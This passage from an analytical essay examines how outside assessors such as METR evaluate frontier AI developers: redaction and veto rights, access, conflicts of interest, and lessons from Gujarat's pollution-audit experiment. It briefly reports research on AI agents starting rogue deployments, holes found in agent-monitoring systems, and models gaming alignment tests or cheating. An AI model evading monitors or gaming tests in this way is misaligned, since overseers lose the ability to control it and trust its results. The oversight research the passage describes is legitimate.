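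Rotating staff regularly would help, as would having a colleague who stays outside the company challenge the team's draft. Cotra relies more on publication. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods instead of giving only a general judgement, other scientists can see which evaluators investigate well and are willing to criticise, and a company will find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. Publication helps less as the developer redacts more, and it does not address questions that a sympathetic assessor never thought to ask.

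### A small circle of trusted assessors

Developers can trust only a limited number of people with their secrets, and they keep choosing from the same few organisations. METR has teams working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also assessed Google and Meta in early 2026. A developer could point to METR to justify turning down an unknown university group, and funders and legislators might conclude that outside assessment is already taken care of. If METR's methods miss a danger, it could go unnoticed at several companies at once.

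Some concentration among assessors is useful, because an assessor who has seen inside several companies can tell when one of them is unusually careless, which a newcomer could not. METR's staff have said that they do not want to discourage competing organisations. OpenAI's choice of four assessors and Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face suggest that more organisations are gaining access, although the developers still decide which ones.

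The shortage of people is harder to solve. The people Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI will have less time for research that anyone can read and repeat. Transluce says embedded assessment cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight, and promises to continue its fully public research and support wider access for others. Whether small nonprofits can keep doing both kinds of work will depend on how fast they can hire.

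### Access that a developer can withdraw

A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the assessor back. Past access does not guarantee future access, since Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The possibility of losing access can influence an assessor even if the developer never mentions it. Transluce, for instance, hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it after seeing what Transluce writes about the pilot.

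Publicity gives an embedded evaluator some protection. Anthropic has announced that METR is in its offices, so expelling METR after a critical report would embarrass the company, and readers would rightly assume it had something to hide. Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But the pledge is voluntary, and a company could keep it while replacing a difficult evaluator with an easier one.

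A developer is more likely to restrict an assessor's access quietly than to expel the assessor. It can approve fewer requests, take longer to answer them or let a pilot expire, and it can usually give a plausible reason, such as security or a busy release schedule. Assessors can make this harder by regularly reporting the conditions they work under. Apollo Research regards its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. A contract could go further by fixing a minimum term, requiring the developer to give public reasons for ending it early, and guaranteeing the assessor a final report. These terms would prevent a developer from ending an awkward investigation unnoticed, though the assessor would still lack the standing of a bank examiner.

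## What assessors may tell the public

Whether an assessor may publish a developer's evidence depends on the terms the two sides agree on. Those terms usually cover a few rights that sound similar but affect readers quite differently.

A publication veto lets the developer stop a report from appearing at all, while a redaction right only lets it remove non-public information. A right to delay lets the developer postpone publication, perhaps until it has fixed a security flaw or until after a product launch. A right to withdraw silently lets the developer leave partway through an assessment without anyone announcing that it took part. The assessor may have the right to say that the developer removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it.

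A developer's veto deprives readers of warnings, but it does not make the published reports less reliable. In the invented example of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, an assessor with full evidence would write 780 clean reports and 220 adverse ones. If developers vetoed every adverse report, a model with a clean report would still have only a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. Readers who knew that the assessor had examined all 1,000 models could treat a missing report as an adverse one, with an 82% chance of danger. But if assessors examined only half the models and nobody said which half, readers could not tell the 110 models with vetoed reports from the 500 that were never assessed, and a model without a report would have a 31% chance of being dangerous. Announcing every assessment when it begins would therefore make it much harder for a developer to hide an adverse finding through a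 veto or a silent withdrawal.

Redaction leaves readers with a conclusion but less evidence for it. Unless the assessor may say that material was redacted, readers can't tell a weak argument from a strong one that the developer has cut. Knowing about the redactions at least lets readers become suspicious, and such suspicion drives disclosure in the unravelling result.

METR published work under three different combinations of these rights in 2026, once with four developers together and twice with Anthropic alone.

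### The Frontier Risk Report

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to become substantially easier within months.

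None of the four companies had the right to stop METR from publishing this unfavorable finding about their systems. METR called this a meaningful improvement over some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

The companies kept other protections. A company could withdraw without anyone disclosing it until it had approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report left out some interesting supporting details without a note. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for information, not for approval, and made small changes in response to their comments.

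Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth started and left. They also learn little about how the four differ, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. If METR had found that one company barely monitored its agents, publishing that finding without naming the company would have cast some suspicion on all four and left the careless one with little reason to improve.

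METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set what it called "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main argument.

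Any careful writer might cut such a claim, but if an assessor holds only unflattering claims to that standard, the report can favour the company even when every sentence in it is true. The main conclusion was hardly flattering, so any bias towards the company cannot have been overwhelming. METR stands by its findings, but it also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and its description of the terms supports that.

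### A review that Anthropic could have stopped

The October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report had worse formal terms, since Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. While Anthropic was checking the text, Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions and made only minor changes to wording and method after its comments.

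This is some evidence that Anthropic does not use its rights just because it has them. But the review was short and drew only on a document Anthropic had written, so the review probably contained few secrets to remove. Even unused, the veto may also have influenced the draft before Anthropic saw it. Jurkovic and colleagues at least told readers about the veto and said they expected different terms in future.

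### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment covered far more sensitive material. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. If better models speed up the research that produces still better ones, models could develop dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed account of METR's work. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, so it began two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to METR's list of what it saw, Anthropic also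 showed them forecasts for a future model. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that it was not unanimous.

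The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| How METR measured the change in pace | Result, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
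| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Calculation that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The best models already solve most of the tasks, so the tests are becoming less able to measure further gains. Nobody knows how closely the scores track ability in messier work.

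Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An assessor without access to internal data could not have made that correction. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

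METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

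As part of its inquiry, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic ended the check before METR reached a conclusion. METR was free to report that Anthropic had ended it, but readers still can't tell whether the findings would have embarrassed the company.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. That right went beyond the narrow, pre-agreed categories Anthropic described in October, perhaps because the work had started before that announcement. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information, under an approach to transparency that METR published in October.

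METR exercised that right at the start of its report, stating that it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden items include key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much better the company has become at getting results from a given amount of computing power. Some of this was hard to describe without revealing it. METR says it has described every redaction that was important for its conclusions, but that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

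| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Misalignment review, October | Research acceleration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over publication | No veto, but each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its information | Anthropic held a veto | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions |
| What the developer could redact | Non-public information about itself | Any part | Any non-public information |
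| What METR told readers about redactions | Only those it considered highly relevant | That there were none | That there were many, with a description of the important ones |
| What the developer removed | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with the harshest contract terms was published intact, while the November assessment lost most of its best evidence even though the developer's contractual right looked milder. How much a developer removes depends at least as much on how much the assessor has learned as on the contract, so a heavily redacted report may rest on a far better investigation than one with no redactions.

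Anthropic's reason is believable for much of what it removed. A rival would learn where to put its own researchers from an estimate of how much a particular change in training had helped, and might learn the same from a list of the bottlenecks Anthropic expects. But outsiders cannot check whether each redaction fits the reason. Companies can have other motives for keeping forecasts private, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market at the time.

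### The August report in two versions

On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The report has a public version and a private one, and METR had read both. The difference between the two versions offers a rare chance to see how a redaction can affect the meaning of a conclusion.

The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

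In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

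METR is right about this. The public statement was accurate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two. A reader in August could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that the company thought the factor might already have passed two. It is also hard to see how a competitor could have used the rounded figure. Anthropic might reply, truthfully, that it gave its honest best estimate and admitted to being less sure of it, but readers also needed to know how close the estimate was to the threshold.

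The line matters because Anthropic's safety framework attaches consequences to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. A threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and research automation could plausibly be the cause. In the same review, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

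An early warning is supposed to give people time to respond. The public learned in November what Anthropic had thought plausible in August, and at twice the old pace, those three months would bring as much progress as six months had before. However, Anthropic let METR publish the embarrassing comparison. The company could redact any non-public information in the review, so it could presumably have removed its private estimate.

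The missing sentence bore directly on one of the report's main questions, though it was probably not the worst thing Anthropic knew. Even a careful reader could not have discovered it from the report.

### Conclusions without their evidence

How much a reader can learn from the November assessment depends on which conclusion they want to use. Public evidence gives the doubling a fair amount of support. METR's overall range of about 1.3 to 3 is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 from the index alone. The hidden evidence may have reassured METR that the index was a sensible guide, but it did not narrow the estimate. Someone who distrusts METR can therefore ignore the hidden evidence and still reach a similar figure.

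The claim that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is harder to check, and it matters for deciding whether Anthropic has reached a twofold speedup. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.7. Anthropic is therefore still below two on the wording that Benzinga reported, which compares research with and without AI, but it may already have reached two on the framework's wording, which compares progress now with progress before. The answer could change on either wording if the true share were 50% or 100%, and readers have little evidence for judging the share themselves.

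Readers have little evidence for judging METR's finding that no obvious bottlenecks would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This finding may be the most important in the assessment for anyone deciding how quickly to act.

Even a heavily redacted report can give informed outsiders enough to dispute a company's account of its own progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, inferred from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier that week, in the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

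Mowshowitz went further and inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This is somewhat plausible, since METR is unlikely to have called the hidden evidence the most informative if it pointed the other way. But METR also wrote that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers who assume that the hidden evidence is decisive therefore credit METR with more certainty than it claims.

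It is also hard to tell which result Anthropic wanted. A doubling in the pace of research is alarming to a regulator but could appeal to prospective investors in Anthropic. While METR was doing its work, Dario Amodei himself called for the industry to slow down. Readers therefore can't use the company's wishes to judge how far to believe the number.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra proposes a stricter standard for such reports. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust them to make the right judgement calls. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident came close to meeting that standard. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. Readers of the November assessment,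 by contrast, have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and they have almost no other basis for evaluating what it says about the bottlenecks.

### The case for keeping secrets

Developers keep information secret mainly to prevent misuse and to protect their lead over competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" in place of the material it cannot publish.

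It is easier to accept withholding information to prevent misuse, which also benefits the public, than to protect a company's lead, which mostly benefits the company. But in a report about the acceleration of AI research, the details that would best prove the acceleration might also teach other companies how to achieve it. If the worry is that the whole industry is moving too fast, publishing those details could speed it up further.

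The practical argument for redaction is that without it there may be no report. Mowshowitz accepts redactions on that condition, though he would have preferred fewer. Demanding too much disclosure could also backfire. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR's note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* acknowledges that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

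However, secrecy between competitors harms safety. Cotra argues that AI companies mainly learn about one another's work from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at these companies study each other's system cards and risk reports to see how others train models to behave well or monitor them, but usually find too little detail to be useful. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from contributing. Cotra thinks they would balance speed and safety differently, because a catastrophe would harm them and they gain much less than the companies' staff from going faster.

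These arguments suggest that different secrets should be treated differently. A technique that makes training more efficient is valuable to a rival, but the public would learn little about risk from it. A way of catching agents that misbehave is also useful to a rival, but the public would want the rival to have it. A single rounded number, such as the factor in the August report, reveals almost nothing. A right to redact "any non-public information" covers all three. An agreement could instead require the developer to state a reason for each redaction, which would at least show readers how much it had removed for safety reasons and how much for business reasons.

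Secrecy also reduces the number of an assessor's own staff who can check its work. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. This is sensible protection against leaks, but it also means that colleagues who might have spotted a weak inference never see the evidence for it.

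### Second readers, governments and delays

One remedy is for somebody outside the developer to read the complete text and tell the public whether the redactions change its meaning. METR has done this several times for Anthropic's own reports. In 2025 it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report on sabotage. For its review of the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public one. The comparison of the two August versions is the best argument for the practice so far, because it revealed something readers would have wanted to know.

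Showing an outside reviewer what a developer left out of a public report helps only if the reviewer's job includes judging the omissions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a February report by Anthropic that relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR saw a supplement containing an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from a staff survey. But it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out, so its involvement should not be read as approval of the redactions.

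In November METR's report needed a second reader, because Anthropic had redacted that report too. Another organisation could read the full text and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether the redactions are as narrow as the developer's reason for them implies. Only a few more people would see the redacted material, and the check would be most convincing if the developer did not choose those people.

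The full report could also go to a government. METR's note on disclosure lists government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients of information too sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the complete November assessment and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could act on evidence that the public cannot see, and they might notice if two companies gave the same excuse for withholding quite different things. The public would still have to rely on other people's accounts of the result, but no longer only on those of METR and the company.

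Delayed release would eventually let anyone check an assessor's conclusions. Commercial secrets lose value as competitors catch up, and if METR is right about the pace of progress, they now lose it about twice as quickly. A developer could agree in advance to publish the evidence behind a redacted conclusion after a year, except for any item it could show was still dangerous. Information that helps people make weapons might have to stay secret indefinitely, but an old estimate of algorithmic progress would not. The evidence would come too late for the decision the report was meant to inform, but it would show whether the assessor had judged well and help readers decide how far to trust its next redacted report.

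As long as assessment is voluntary, all of this requires the developer's consent, and an assessor may hesitate to press for it. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It told readers how much Anthropic had removed, but they cannot tell whether it would have objected more strongly if it had not needed future access.

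## Independence from the company being assessed

An assessor can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. METR, for example, takes no fees from the companies it assesses but admits that it needs their goodwill. A developer may choose the assessor, pay for the work, decide what it covers or be able to end it. The assessor's staff may also have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the company. Each of these gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, but they need different remedies. Public funding does not remove personal ties, and banning assessors from holding shares does not stop a developer from refusing them access the next year.

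### Three assessors compared

Anthropic chose METR for its embedded team and can make it leave. Anthropic does not pay METR, which relies on donors. According to METR's *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic, the company it will assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work on testing Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user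 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole could easily survive losing one client, but Faculty probably has more to lose. A consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI would also have a reason not to announce that a product it relies on is dangerous.

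Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, and no developer can dismiss its staff, but a developer can still limit what they see. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, it could not verify that the final configuration of the safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that this left the public with only OpenAI's assurance that it did. The institute also recruits from the industry (Geoffrey Irving, for example, joined its leadership from Google DeepMind), and in 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using AI in public services. Governments can also interfere with their own assessors. The US government reportedly told its institute to stop publishing evaluations, according to the weekly roundup *AI #172*.

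| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic | The government, but the developer decides whether to admit it |
| Who pays | Donors, while developers supply free use of models | Anthropic | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Anthropic and Accenture, with many details unsettled | The institute, within the access it gets |
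| Who can end the work | Anthropic or METR | Anthropic or Accenture | The developer, by withholding models, or the government |
| Other ties | Friendships, shared offices, moves between jobs | A large commercial relationship | Staff from developers, and a government that wants to use their products |

The British institute is the most financially independent of the three, but a developer that doesn't want to be assessed can usually keep all of them out.

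### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, before Anthropic announced that METR's team had started, Gyges called personal ties the most serious objection. METR had disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and a similar history between the accountant's managers and the client's managers would also matter. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside by that standard.

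Gyges also doubts that METR is financially independent. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR is also linked to Anthropic less directly, through Coefficient Giving, the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient's primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. It also funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that this money would end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof.

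The remaining objections concern staff and authority. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of METR's staff worked directly on evaluating models. Gyges also points out that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers, but chose an arrangement it can cancel.

### What METR's money and record show

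The financial objection is the weakest of these. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If the RAND money is part of that total, it makes up about a seventh. An earlier grant of about $17 million came through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A donor who pays METR to look for dangers also has little obvious reason to want it to find none, even if their wealth includes shares in Anthropic.

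A weaker version of the objection still applies to much of the field. METR's published donation rule covers employees of AI companies but does not mention investors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies going public. Safety nonprofits may therefore have more to spend when investors value AI companies highly. This incentive is much vaguer than payment from a client, but an assessor cannot remove it by refusing fees.

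Free tokens are more like access than income, because an assessor has to run a model to test it and METR could not spend the tokens on salaries. But a developer can stop supplying them, which adds to its influence over METR.

A single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These findings count against the claim that METR is too small to be useful, but they also support Gyges's worry about coverage. If one person can find several vulnerabilities in three weeks, there are probably more that nobody has had time to look for.

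The critical findings are also some evidence of independence, since an assessor wholly under a company's influence would not have published them. Findings about holes in a developer's monitoring are weaker evidence, because the developer usually wants to hear about them so it can fix them. METR's comparison of the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report is stronger evidence because it was more awkward for the company, though METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how METR and Anthropic would behave if a finding threatened to stop a major release.

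Gyges accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. But METR had said in 2024 that it did not claim to have audited anyone or to be providing meaningful oversight, so it is fairer to blame the company for the comparison.

The personal ties are harder to address. METR has been candid about them, but readers still can't tell how much to discount a particular conclusion because of them. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. METR could afford this and would not need any developer's permission.

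### Conflicts that a checklist misses

Assessors have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, publishes a standard, AEF-1, that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a disclosure checklist. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with the rules of scientific journals and medical associations and finds many gaps in it.

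The checklist question covers only people who work for the developer or its direct competitors while working on the evaluation, not those who recently left or may soon join. *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, does not show that a researcher who worked on the report had recently left OpenAI for METR. Another researcher advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

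Ties to a competitor can bias an assessor against the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot address the bias that may come from an evaluator's hope of future access.

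None of this shows that anyone slanted a conclusion, and METR itself disclosed the job talks. Still, the question on the checklist is badly chosen, because people seldom hold jobs on both sides at once, while moves between AI companies and the groups that assess them are common. A long ban on anyone with recent industry experience would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. As a compromise, American heart associations let members of their treatment guideline panels who have ties to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, an evaluator who is discussing a job with Anthropic could help interpret its data but have no part in the conclusions.

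### Auditors who compete for clients

Commercial auditors also worry about what will happen when developers choose their own assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or saying who is qualified, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped design the controls it is reviewing. If it finds a serious problem, the developer may dispute the finding or press for a narrower scope.

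Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects auditors "who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't."

Both have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that required accreditation would bring business to such firms and might exclude nonprofits that know far more about frontier models. But the warning fits what researchers have seen elsewhere. *Outsider Oversight*, an academic paper on what AI audits could learn from other fields, notes that conflicts of interest can compromise audits of companies' environmental and social records. In one Indian state, economists measured how competition for clients had affected audits, and then changed the rules.

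### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires many of its heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times and measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

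Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time, but taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price alone suggested that some auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

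| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |
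| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to re-check some of the plants audited that way, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

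The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, about a third of the "compliant" readings under the old rules were really over the limit, compared with about 8% under the new ones. This assumes that auditors rarely reported a clean plant as dirty.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the change. The plants also responded by polluting less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

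Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to take the measurements. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

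### What carries over to AI

Many of Gujarat's auditors invented results, which AI assessors are not known to do. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties before the experiment, but they failed while plants could still pick their auditors and pay for the reports. The most useful lesson for AI is that a code of conduct for assessors is unlikely to achieve much if developers keep the same powers.

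A central pool would help most with commercial firms such as Accenture. Developers could pay into a fund and someone else could assign the assessors, which is close to what Anthropic says it would prefer. The pool would help less with METR, which already refuses fees. Developers' control over access gives them roughly the leverage over METR that fees gave plants over auditors in Gujarat, and a pool that controlled only the money would not change that. The important change for METR would be the other half of the Gujarat scheme, under which a plant could not dismiss its assigned auditor.

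Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers and not many more groups able to assess them, so the same people would keep meeting. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. A random draw might also send biologists to examine a system for monitoring AI agents. To avoid this, whoever ran the pool could draw at random within each speciality that has more than one qualified group.

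Re-checking is the part of the Gujarat approach that transfers worst to frontier AI. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same chimney with the same methods and compare the results with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Frontier AI has no comparable numerical limit for its most serious risks. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Even a model's abilities can be hard to measure. Two honest assessors of GPT-5.6 Sol could have published figures that differed by a factor of about 25, depending on how they counted its cheating. If a scheme paid assessors for agreeing with each other, they would learn to predict each other's choices, which would not necessarily make their findings correct.

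A second assessor could still usefully re-check narrower questions by rerunning a test, checking whether a log supports a sentence in a risk report, or reading a random sample of the alerts that the first assessor dismissed. This would catch carelessness and some favouritism, but not a mistaken idea of what to measure.

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run more cleanly on the day, whereas the re-checks came without warning. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. An embedded assessor can make something close to an unannounced visit if they can open the records of ordinary internal use on any day, rather than only testing the model by appointment.

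The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cleaned up because they knew the regulator would now receive reliable reports. Most of METR's findings go to readers who have no comparable power over a developer.

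## What governments add: legal powers and official secrecy

Most of the public bodies that assess frontier AI cannot require access to a model, whereas Gujarat's regulator could cut off a polluter's electricity. A government assessor's contribution depends on four assets: the power to demand information, the power to punish false answers, classified knowledge of threats, and the authority to act on a finding. Bank examiners have all of these except the classified knowledge. In frontier AI, governments have divided them somewhat awkwardly among different bodies.

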